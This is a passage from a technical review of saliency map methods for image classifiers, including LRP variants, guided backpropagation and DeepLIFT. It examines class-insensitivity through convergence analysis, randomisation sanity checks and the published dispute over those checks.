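To use CSC as a detector, we also need the converse, that aligned signals imply a rank-1 matrix. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n ≤ m, this holds if the matrix maps m linearly independent vectors to the same direction. Sixt and colleagues claim that n such vectors are enough, but the matrix [[1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1]] has rank 2 and sends the independent vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) to the same point. The method still works because it chooses vectors at random, and a matrix of rank 2 or more sends two normally distributed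 vectors to exactly parallel results with probability zero.

The cosine between two signals can be used to estimate how close C is to rank 1. Suppose C stretches one direction s times as much as a second and suppresses all others. After C is applied, the median angle between two random signals is about 2/s radians. A cosine of 0.99 means an angle of 8°, so s is about 14. A cosine of 1 − 10⁻⁶ means an angle of 0.08°, so s is about 1,400. Sixt and colleagues could have measured these ratios from the singular values of C, but for a large network C is huge and its singular values take a lot of computation.

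In a convolutional layer, CSC uses a cosine computed separately at each grid position, so it measures only local convergence. The balance between positions may still vary, which matters for the repaired rules.

### What CSC found in the three networks

Every method that Sixt and colleagues tested reached a cosine of at least 0.99, except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which measures changes from a reference input. LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+ rule and PatternNet were among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially.

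Guided backpropagation and its relatives also belong to the converging group. This fits the theory of image recovery, because a method that returns something close to a copy of the image from any starting signal must turn two random signals into similar results.

For all methods, the cosine jumps at the last step, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues attribute this to the input having only three channels. In three dimensions, the absolute cosine of two random directions has a median of 0.5, while in 512 dimensions it is close to 0. The values at the first convolutional layer are therefore easier to interpret than those at the pixels.

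The most surprising result is from the small network, where the z+ rule reached a median above 1 − 10⁻⁶ with only six layers. Depth can't be the main cause there. A more likely cause is the width of the layers, which makes each backward step an average over many neurons.

### A new answer and a new question

Arras and colleagues (2022) suggested that the problem might appear mainly in networks with very many layers. They had found that z+ maps highlighted the right objects in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt that network, reaching 93.47% accuracy, and tested whether its maps depended on the answer.

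They took 1,000 z+ maps for correct answers. For each, they made a second map for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and a third for the correct answer to a different question about the same picture. In their examples, changing the answer made no visible difference, but changing the question moved the highlighted region. Across all the maps, changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels that differed by nearly the full range as changing the answer did. Some pixels changed that much even when only the answer was new, possibly because a negative logit reverses the sign of the whole map before rescaling.

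The question affects the map because it is part of the input. The network's convolutional layers produce an 8×8 grid, and the next part attaches a numerical version of the question to each of the 4,096 pairs of positions it compares. A new question therefore changes the activations and, through them, the z+ matrices, whereas a new answer changes only the logit from which the relevance starts. So these maps depend on the input, which a viewer can easily mistake for dependence on the decision.

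### Giving negative contributions more weight

LRP-αβ lets some negative relevance through when β is above zero, but the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 does not prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues report that LRP-αβ does not converge when α and β are large enough, but its maps are then rather noisy.

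A rough calculation for random weights suggests why a few negative entries don't help much. Every column of the backward matrix still adds up to α − β = 1, so the total relevance survives each layer. Take two signals with the same total, in a layer of N neurons with N equally active inputs. Their difference changes at each layer by a factor of about

√( (π(α² + β²) − 1) / N )

For N = 512, this factor is 0.06 for the z+ rule, 0.17 for α = 2 and β = 1, and 0.50 for α = 5 and β = 4. All three are below 1, so the signals converge. With 64 neurons, the factor for α = 5 and β = 4 rises to 1.4, and the difference between the signals grows. The signals for two classes stay distinct only if the negative share is large relative to the width of the layer.

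Users meanwhile moved in the other direction. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but researchers found α = 1 and β = 0 "more stable" on the deeper GoogLeNet. This stability is not necessarily good, because a map that has lost the influence of the later layers is also stable.

### DeepLIFT and what happens without the mixing

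DeepLIFT is the only modified backpropagation method that passed all the tests of Sixt and colleagues. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced it in 2017. It explains the difference between the logit for the image x and the logit for a reference x⁰, which can be all zeros or a blurred copy of the image. Instead of the gradient, it sends back ratios of finite differences such as

(f(x) − f(x⁰)) / (x − x⁰)

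It also keeps two signals, r⁺ for positive and r⁻ for negative relevance. In a linear layer, the positive one follows the rule

r⁺ₗ = M ⊙ ( (Wₗ⁺)ᵀ r⁺ₗ₊₁ + (Wₗ⁻)ᵀ r⁻ₗ₊₁ )

where Wₗ⁺ and Wₗ⁻ contain the positive and negative weights, and M selects the inputs that are higher for the image than for the reference. The negative signal follows a matching rule. The second term lets negative relevance from above flow into the positive signal below through the negative weights. If both signals equal r, the bracket is simply Wₗᵀr, the step that the gradient takes.

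To test whether this mixing protects DeepLIFT, Sixt and colleagues removed it. In their altered version, the positive signal passes only through positive weights and the negative signal only through negative ones. The positive signal then passes through a chain of non-negative matrices, to which the theorem applies. The negative chain converges too, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. The theory therefore predicts that the altered method collapses, and it did, at about the same speed as the z+ rule. (On ResNet-50, rounding problems pushed its cosine to 0 in the first layers.)

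The rotation matrix [[0.8, −0.6], [0.6, 0.8]] behaves similarly. The angle between the columns for two classes is 90° after any number of layers. If we replace the −0.6 with 0, the angle is 53° after one layer and 8° after ten.

This ablation is better evidence for the theory than the comparison between methods, because DeepLIFT differs from the z+ rule in many ways but from its altered version in only one. Passing the tests doesn't make a DeepLIFT map correct. The map explains a difference from the reference, so a user who chooses a blurred image as the reference is asking a different question from one who chooses zeros.

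### Composite rules

LRP's developers took a different approach and stopped using one rule for the whole network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a combination that was already common in practice, and they measured its effect:

- In the dense layers near the output, LRP-0 or the version with a small constant in the denominator.
- In the convolutional layers, LRP-αβ with α = 1 or α = 2.
- In the first layer or layers, optionally a "flat" rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs.

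The dense layers now use signed contributions, so the class can influence the signal there. The convolutional layers keep a rule that gives smooth pictures.

To measure the gain, they used images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Their score is the share of the positive relevance that falls inside the box of the explained class:

μ = R_in / R_tot

A weighted version multiplies μ by the area of the image divided by the area of the box, so that small objects count for more. A map that spreads relevance evenly gets a weighted score of 1. The score makes sense only if the classifier relies on the object. In a check of this, covering the object with an average colour lowered the class score more than covering the background did.

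They tested CaffeNet on Pascal VOC, whose images often contain objects from several classes, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the table, small objects are those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image.

| Method | VOC, weighted | VOC, share for small objects | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, share for all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.547 |
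| z+ rule | 1.486 | 0.163 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2 | 1.843 | 0.205 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.212 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| LRP-0 | 2.128 | 0.236 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.306 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 2, with flat rule | 2.716 | 0.307 | 1.902 | 0.714 |

The composite rules do clearly better on VOC. With α = 1, changing the z+ rule only in the dense layers nearly doubles the share for small objects. VOC is also the fairer test of class sensitivity, because a map that marks every object scores lower whenever the picture contains another class.

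The gain on ImageNet is much smaller. On the unweighted score, the composite with α = 1 does slightly worse than the plain z+ rule, and guided backpropagation comes within 0.004 of the best result. Each ImageNet picture has only one class label, so a method can score well by marking whatever is in the foreground. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that the composite rules consistently outperform the others. This is true of the weighted VOC scores but not of every column in the results table.

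When relevance is summed inside a box, a few pixels with extreme scores can dominate the sum. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejected a similar measure for this reason, as the effect made the plain gradient rank best on ResNet-50. It instead counted how many of the n highest-scored pixels fall into a box of n pixels. This weakness probably did not decide the VOC result, because LRP-0 scored well below the composites even though its noisy maps should benefit most.

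### What a coarse grid can and cannot locate

Sixt and colleagues object that the signals still converge under the composite rules, only from a different starting point. On VGG-16, the two random signals stayed apart in the dense layers and began to align once the backward pass reached the layers using LRP-αβ. If this local convergence is complete, the class can only rescale a fixed pattern at each position of the 7×7 grid below the dense layers, so it controls 49 numbers in a map of about 50,000 pixels.

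One of Kohlbrenner and colleagues' pictures supports this reading. When they applied the flat rule throughout the convolutional layers, the fine detail disappeared, but a coarse patch remained over the right animal. They compare this map to class activation mapping, a method that directly shows how strongly each position of the last convolutional grid supports a class. Much of the information about the class therefore survives without the fine detail.

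That is often enough to locate an object. Each position in VGG-16's grid corresponds to a square of about 32×32 pixels in a 224×224 image, although each position's part of the pattern spreads beyond its square and overlaps with its neighbours' parts. A dog on the left and a cat on the right fall into different squares, and the gains on VOC show that the composite maps distinguish such objects. However, the location is rough. For small VOC objects, even the best composite put only 31% of its positive relevance inside the box.

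The grid is too coarse to show which details of an object mattered. If a cat's eye and the fur around it lie in the same square, changing the explained class can brighten or dim both together, but not one alone. The map still contains crisp outlines of the eye and the fur because the early layers respond to them, and a viewer may take these outlines as evidence that those details mattered. Outlines also call for caution because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, the modified maps tend to emphasise contours, whereas networks like these rely heavily on texture. Such a network can classify a cat shape filled with elephant skin as an elephant.

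The composite rules help less with ResNet-50, where Sixt and colleagues found that the rules did not prevent global convergence. The network averages over all positions of its last grid before the single dense layer, and its last convolutions mix relevance across most of that grid. The distribution of relevance across positions, which would have carried information about the class, therefore evens out.

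### Subtracting a second map

Another repair accepts that maps for different classes share most of their content and removes the shared part. The contrastive LRP of Gu and colleagues makes one map R for the class and a second, R_dual, for its opposite, then computes

max(0, R − R_dual)

They represent the opposite of "zebra" in one of two ways. The first spreads the zebra score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it back from them. The second reverses the sign of the weights that lead to the zebra logit. Because LRP conserves relevance, the map for "zebra" and the map for its opposite have the same total, so one can be subtracted directly from the other.

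In pictures with zebras and elephants, the plain z+ maps on VGG-16 marked both animals whichever class was being explained, while the contrastive maps marked only the animal being explained. To measure the improvement, Gu and colleagues found the highest-scored pixel in each map, replaced the 9×9 pixels around it with the dataset average and measured how far the class score fell. On AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 for the first contrastive version. The difference was smaller on VGG-16, where the average drop was 0.371 for LRP, 0.384 for the first contrastive version and 0.391 for the second.

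Guided backpropagation achieved 0.448 on VGG-16, more than either, although its maps barely depend on the class. So the drop in score is a poor measure of class sensitivity when most pictures have one main object. The same objection applies to part of the other test, which checks whether the strongest areas of a map lie inside the object's box. Contrastive LRP beat plain LRP on that test, but guided backpropagation beat both on VGG-16 in some settings.

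Contrastive excitation backpropagation, by Zhang, Bargal and colleagues (2018), came first and makes the subtraction inside the last dense layer. Its signal below that layer is

(Z⁺ − N⁺) vₖ

where Z⁺ is the usual z+ matrix and N⁺ is the same matrix computed from the weights with their signs reversed. All the layers below are linear once the image is fixed, so subtracting at the top or at the pixels gives the same result. Apart from scale, clipping and the rule for the first layer, this is the second version of contrastive LRP.

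Sixt and colleagues agree that both methods increase class sensitivity, but argue that neither stops the convergence. In the two-neuron network, the maps for the two classes differ by only (0.027, −0.027) after three layers. Clipping the negative value gives (0.027, 0), and the display stretches this to (1, 0), which looks completely certain. After fourteen layers, only rounding error would remain, and the display would stretch it in the same way. Adding dense layers to a network could therefore make contrastive excitation backpropagation insensitive to the class again.

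For VGG-16, there is good evidence that the remainder contains more than rounding errors. Gu and colleagues chose eight neurons in the network's first dense layer that were active for a photograph of a toy shop. Plain LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight, while the contrastive maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda. When they covered the patch with the highest score in one neuron's contrastive map, that neuron's activation usually fell more than the others'. This tests the maps against the network's behaviour, using the other neurons as controls. The test covers only one photograph in detail, though they report similar results for other neurons and patch sizes.

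The choice of the opposite can also introduce errors. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of a hidden neuron, so the relevance ends up on the wrong input. Its alternative is to start LRP from the gradient of the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. This again changes only the signal at the top, so it can't by itself prevent the convergence further down.

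*Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019), by Nam and colleagues, compares the contributions of individual neurons. Sixt and colleagues did not test it, so their CSC results do not show whether it converges.

### Newer comparisons

Later work confirms that the choice of rules matters a great deal. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested several configurations of LRP and found that it could locate objects better than all the other methods compared, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. The result was also sensitive to the network's architecture, as expected from the difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-50. A good score for LRP on one network is therefore little evidence about its maps on another.

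*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) proposes a new rule and compares it with the gamma rule and with LRP-αβ at α = 2, on VGG-16 and the similar VGG-19. The rule's developers kept only a given percentage of the most relevant pixels and measured how accurately the network still classified the image. The new rule gave higher accuracy than the other LRP rules, and its maps concentrated more on the objects. This test does not show whether the maps depend on the class being explained, because a map that marked the main object for every class would also do well. Repeating the random-logit test with the new rule would answer that question directly.

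## Experiments that randomise the network, and the dispute over what they show

Another way to find out whether a saliency map depends on the later layers is to replace their trained weights with random ones and check whether the map changes. If it stays the same, it can't help a user find a fault in those weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this test. Sixt and colleagues later used it against LRP, and some of LRP's developers then disputed what the test can show.

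### How the test works

In cascading randomisation, the experimenter gives random weights to the top layer, then to the top two, and so on until no trained weights remain. In independent randomisation, the experimenter gives random weights to a single layer and leaves the others trained. Adebayo and colleagues did this with Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and with small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

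The first step of the cascade is closely related to the random-logit test, because random weights in the last layer amount to a class the network was never trained to recognise.

They also ran a label test, in which they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. Such a network can only memorise its training set, and it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps resemble those of a properly trained network, the maps reveal little about how images relate to labels. Unlike the first steps of the cascade, this test changes every layer at once.

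They compared the maps from before and after with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from the lowest score to the highest.
- The same correlation on absolute values, which treats evidence for and against the class alike.
- SSIM, for ImageNet only.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of edges in each part of a picture, also for ImageNet only.

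### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient to give a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from the two failing methods did not change at all, however much of the network they randomised.

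Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image (usually black) to the actual image, then multiplies it by the difference between the two. For both methods, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute correlation, SSIM and HOG stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird after several steps of randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues then multiplied an image by random numbers in place of a gradient, and found that the structure of the image dominated the product. So the structure a viewer recognises in these maps comes mostly from the image.

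Whether a method passes can also depend on the similarity measure. After Inception v3 was randomised, Grad-CAM's maps were still about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation, although Grad-CAM counts as having passed.

In the label test, the gradient changed substantially when the network had learned random labels. Guided backpropagation also changed visibly, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

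### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector and found that the maps most like it came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed the randomisation tests.

They explain the resemblance with a very small network that slides a single 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and sums over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to active neurons in the surrounding 3×3 block. In a uniform area, all nine neurons are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, some neurons are active and others inactive, so the value differs. The edges therefore show up even if the filter is random.

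This derivation is about the ordinary gradient, which passes the randomisation test, so a method can pass the test and still draw edges. The derivation covers only one layer. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks but do not prove it.

### More methods, and a bug

Sixt and colleagues ran the cascade on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with many more methods. They report failures for the z+ rule, deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad. The SSIM for these methods stayed close to 1 even when some convolutional layers had random weights. DeepLIFT passed, as it did in their other tests.

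For the z+ rule and deep Taylor decomposition, randomising the last layer sometimes made the logit negative, which reversed the sign of the whole map. Sixt and colleagues therefore also computed the SSIM with the inverted map and reported the higher value, so such a reversal counts as no change in their figures.

The composite rules did better on VGG-16, where their maps changed when the weights were randomised. But the same image structure seemed only to brighten or dim locally, as local convergence predicts.

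Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the original code for guided backpropagation, which had kept its maps identical even when the early layers were random. The claim that the maps never change is therefore wrong, which fits the finding of Nie and colleagues that the map blurs when the first convolutional layer is random. Sixt and colleagues still saw the failure at the later layers with their own implementation. In the original paper, guided backpropagation maps of a skeletal X-ray are practically indistinguishable between a trained network and a completely random one, but the bug may have contributed to that.

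### Signs and black pixels

The first objection was to an earlier version of the test. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), by the same group, had reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. A short reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), showed that for integrated gradients on MNIST the similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

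One was to include black pixels. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Two maps that agree on so many zeros have a high rank correlation even if the other scores are unrelated. If z is the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, and all other scores are positive and independent, the rank correlation is about

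3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

For z = 0.5 this gives 0.86, in line with the simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, where the correlation exceeded 0.8. For z = 0.8 it gives 0.98. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, and settled at around 0.4. It could hardly go lower, because both maps are still multiplied by the image. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by different random vectors have an average correlation of 0.424.

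The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero, and parts of a digit 8 in the pictures flipped from positive to negative.

The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues includes signed correlations, so integrated gradients has a mixed result there rather than a plain failure. Sundararajan and Taly write that they have not shown any explanation method to be trustworthy, only that the original evidence did not show the methods to be untrustworthy.

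The objection does not weaken the evidence against the z+ rule. The rule's maps have a single sign, so taking absolute values can only hide a reversal of the whole map's sign. The rule gives zero relevance to zero pixels, which could inflate a correlation on MNIST, but Sixt and colleagues measured SSIM on photographs. Guided backpropagation gives scores of both signs, but it also failed when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs.

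### Whether the task decides the result

In an MNIST image, the digit is the only object. A random network might respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a correct map of the trained network would also show the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the similarity of the two networks' maps therefore can't be used to judge the method. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because most of its pictures show one centred object.

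They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map has to look different from the map of a random network:

- Half the MNIST images lose their bottom half, and the network has to detect whether this has happened.
- Each MNIST image gets a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing next to the digit. One network learns to name the digit, and another learns to name the addition. Both reach an accuracy of 0.99.
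- Each image consists of two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from the first group of classes determines the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reaches an accuracy of about 0.77.

In the examples shown, guided backpropagation and the gradient both highlight the object that matters, and their maps differ clearly from those of a random network. In the example with the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map covers only the espresso, while a random network's map covers both.

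Yona and Greenfeld present this as a correction for confounding, because the task influences both the trained model and the choice of images. The term doesn't quite fit. The test compares two models on the same image, and fixing the image already blocks the influence they describe. What does vary is the size of the effect, which can be near zero for one task and large for another. Their formula averages it over tasks:

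Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ the model trained on task t, and M′ the random model. Suppose an intact digit could come from either of two equally likely tasks, ordinary digit recognition or detecting a missing half. All the images in the first task are intact but only half of those in the second are, so the digit has a probability of 1/3 of coming from the second. If guided backpropagation gives the same map for the trained and random models on the first task, the average difference is still a third of the difference on the second. A method therefore passes if its map depends on the model in almost any task. Yona and Greenfeld accept this and conclude that the test is too weak to distinguish the methods.

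Their results count against the view that guided backpropagation only redraws the image, since its map left out the baboon. But they don't show that the map depends on the later layers. Each comparison is with a completely random network or one trained for another purpose, so the early layers can differ too, and guided backpropagation is known to depend on those. For example, the digit network may have learned to ignore circles in its first few layers. A more decisive experiment would train one network with shared early layers and two separate sets of later layers, one to name the digit and one to name the shape. If switching between the two sets moved the map from the digit to the shape, the map would have to depend on the later layers.

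There is other evidence that the task matters. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and the task change.

### Why noise gets a good score

The most detailed critique of the randomisation test is by Binder and colleagues. They set out to explain why guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do poorly on this test but beat the gradient methods in occlusion tests. They blame the randomisation test, first for how it measures similarity.

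For a small window in two maps A and B, SSIM is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean score in the window, σ² the variance and σ_AB the covariance between the maps. C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the range of the scores. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares patterns. Suppose the means and variances are fixed and the covariance is not negative. The second factor then grows with σ_AB, so the SSIM has its lowest absolute value when σ_AB is zero, where it is at most

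C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Theorem 1 of Binder and colleagues shows that a method that returns random numbers gets the best possible score, because two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance. Adebayo and colleagues had already measured this when they calibrated their tests, finding an average SSIM of 0.00027 between gradient maps and Gaussian noise.

A method can also appear more sensitive to the network if its maps are partly noise. For example, a method that ignores the later layers produces maps with the same pattern before and after randomisation. If that pattern has variance 1 and the method adds independent noise with variance 9 to each map, the covariance between the maps stays at 1 while each map's variance rises to 10. The SSIM then falls from 1 to about 0.1 (if the means are equal and the constants negligible), although the method is no more sensitive to the network than before.

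Replacing SSIM doesn't solve the problem, since Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps. Two uncorrelated maps with mean zero have a mean squared difference of 2, and in their experiments the gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value. A lack of noise may also explain Grad-CAM's odd result, because its maps are smooth and coarse.

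However, the gradient, unlike a random number generator, gives the same map each time for the same network. Its noise comes from fluctuations in the gradient of a deep ReLU network, and new weights produce new fluctuations. The gradient map therefore does depend on the later layers, but the size of the change doesn't show how much of it is meaningful. Making each map twice with an unchanged network would expose a method that returns random numbers, but it wouldn't show how much of the gradient's change is meaningful.

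### What survives a random top

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some similarity to the original when the network's upper layers, g, are randomised and its lower layers, φ, stay trained. If φ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever g is, so a good explanation should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after g is randomised.

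They show this on VGG-16 by randomising everything above layer 12 with five seeds and applying a composite version of LRP. In the heatmaps for a photograph of a fish, the fish's outline and the fingers holding it stay visible, while the lake and the grass stay dark. A map of the total activation at layer 12 already shows a similar division.

The argument is sound for pixels to which the lower layers do not respond at all. It explains why dark areas stay dark, but not why bright areas should keep their relative strengths. In the photographs of zebras and elephants that Gu and colleagues used, the lower layers presumably respond to both animals, so a lack of response can't explain why the z+ rule marks both whichever class one explains.

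Skip connections preserve more. Suppose the copied input contributes 4 to a logit of 5, and the weighted branch contributes 1. New weights in that branch can change the 1 but not the 4. If we treat the layers above as linear, the whole output splits in the same way:

f(x; θ) = A(x; θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the randomised weights. An explanation that respects sums must then also have a part that stays the same.

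Binder and colleagues confirmed this on ResNet-34. After they randomised one late layer, the 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their old values, so a completely new LRP map would have misled a user. The map stayed largely the same. Of its two components, only the weaker one, from the weighted branch, changed much, as expected.

This is a strong objection to independent randomisation in networks with skip connections, but it no longer applies once the cascade has randomised the final dense layer, because B(x) then goes through random weights too. It also can't explain why the same methods failed on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

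### The theorem on large activations

The last argument applies to any ReLU network. Even if the weights above a layer are random, neurons with large activations will probably contribute more to the output than neurons with small ones. Theorem 2 of Binder and colleagues makes this precise for a single neuron that receives two sets of inputs. Every activation in the first set is at least K times every activation in the second, and the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

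Write L for the summed contribution of the large set and S for that of the small set. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, so their ratio S/L has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The probability that S/L is at least 1 is at most

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / γ), with γ = √(size of small set / size of large set)

The theorem gives this value as the exact probability, but the proof shows only that it is an upper bound. The probability equals the bound when all the large activations are equal and exactly K times the small ones.

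In the simplest case, one neuron has activation 3 and another has activation 1, so K = 3 and γ = 1. The formula gives 1/2 − 0.398 = 0.102. Readers can easily mistake which event this value refers to, because the ratio also exceeds 1 when both contributions are negative and S is the more negative.

| Event, for K = 3 and sets of equal size | Probability |
|---|---|
| S is at least L, given that L is positive | 0.102 |
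| L is positive and S is at least L | 0.051 |
| S is larger than L in absolute value | 0.205 |
| S is at least L, with no condition | 0.5 |

The theorem as stated describes the event in the second row but gives the value for the first. The proof does include the condition that L is positive. The third row is the most relevant to a map of absolute scores, and in that row the small activation gets the larger absolute score about one time in five.

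The sizes of the sets also matter. With nine small activations for every large one, γ is 3 and the value in the first row rises to 0.25. The small set's contribution is then larger in absolute value half the time. But that contribution is spread over more neurons, and the first-row value for the average contribution per neuron is only 0.035. Binder and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks, averaged over 1,000 images, and found them rather low.

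To connect contributions to maps, they use a property they call monotonicity. If two inputs feed only the same neuron and both contribute positively, the one that contributes more must not get the smaller score. They prove that gradient × input, Shapley values and LRP-αβ have this property, and conclude that regions with large activations will dominate the map whether or not the top layers of the network are randomised.

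This supports the claim that a faithful map can stay partly similar, but it doesn't explain why some methods fail and others pass. Gradient × input has the same property as the z+ rule, yet its signed map changes as soon as the top layers do. Guided backpropagation failed, but the proof doesn't cover it because the method doesn't multiply by the activations. It can therefore give a higher score to a weakly active input with a large weight than to a strongly active input with a small weight.

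### Maps from small activations only

Zheng and colleagues tested whether large activations keep the maps the same. They started the backward pass at different layers of a trained VGG-16, once from the largest 10% of the activations and once from the smallest 10% of those above zero. They did this with guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule.

When Zheng and colleagues started in the lower layers, the two maps differed noticeably. The difference shrank as they moved the starting layer up, and in the higher layers both maps matched the original, even though one of them used none of the large activations. They conclude that the size of the activations does not determine whether a map survives randomisation.

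The experiment shows that dominance by large activations isn't needed to explain why these maps stay the same when only the upper layers change. For the z+ rule, convergence to a rank-1 matrix predicts this result. The experiment doesn't refute Theorem 2, which is about random weights, because none of the weights here were random. The two explanations may apply at different depths. Near the input, few layers remain to even out the signals, so the size of the activations still matters, as the differences in the lower layers indicate.

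### How far the critique reaches

Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's parameters should change its predictions and therefore its explanations. But they think the similarity score should be used only as "a binary test" of whether randomisation has an effect, and not to choose between two methods that both pass.

Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek also co-wrote the original LRP paper, so they have an interest in the outcome. Anyone can check the theorems, so this interest is no reason to doubt them. It does make the four more credible when they concede that a yes-or-no check is enough to count against LRP's z+ rule.

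The critique does undermine rankings by SSIM. If one method scores 0.2 and another 0.4, the first may just be noisier. A lower score is therefore not a good reason to prefer the gradient to a smoother method, nor is a small difference in score a good reason to prefer DeepLIFT to LRP-0.

It has much less effect on scores close to 1, because independent noise lowers similarity and can't produce two nearly identical maps. A high score could still be legitimate if the network had hardly changed, as in the ResNet-34 example. But Binder and colleagues argue only that similarity should stay well above zero, not that it should stay near 1 after the final layer of VGG-16 has been randomised.

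Several other findings don't rely on random networks. Binder and colleagues object that a randomised model is implausible and unlike anything a user would deploy. Their objection doesn't apply to the random-logit test, which keeps the trained model and changes only the class, or to CSC, which uses neither SSIM nor random weights. The proof that non-negative matrices converge doesn't depend on any measure of image similarity. So the finding that the z+ rule is insensitive to class would stand without the randomisation test.

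### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggest repairing the test by measuring changes only at pixels to which the unrandomised layers respond, or by leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that these repairs are hard to define formally or have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be universal. They also think that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes the strongly activated features. However, modified backpropagation already depends on the early layers, so this would test something different.

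Hedström and colleagues proposed two further versions of the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. The first averages each method's maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the influence of noise. By the reasoning above, this should raise the gradient's similarity scores and so shrink its apparent advantage. It should barely change the z+ rule's scores, because averaging can't separate maps that were already almost identical. The second version measures how much more complex a map becomes when the entire network is randomised, instead of how similar the maps are. This avoids the problem with SSIM, but it randomises the early layers too, so the result can't show whether a map depends on the later ones.

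The original test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new classifier called HiT, measuring similarity with absolute rank correlation and Pearson correlation. The paper takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity rules out a map that ignores the weights, but a map of pure noise would also score low.

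## Tests by occlusion, retraining and known answers

If a photograph contains only one object, a map that doesn't depend on the class can still highlight the pixels that affect the network's output. This is why LRP and guided backpropagation have done well in some tests that don't change the network's weights, even though both do badly when researchers change the class or randomise the later layers.

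### Covering the highest-scored regions

An occlusion test covers the parts of an image with the highest scores and measures how far the network's output falls. Binder and colleagues ran one on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they picked the 30 regions with the highest average score and replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image. The regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so together they covered at most 4% or 13% of a 224×224-pixel image.

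Covering the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the class probability substantially more than covering those chosen by the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. Because of this result, the paper questions the randomisation tests. It acknowledges that occlusion is an imperfect criterion too, because the altered images are partly implausible and covering the regions differently would give different measurements.

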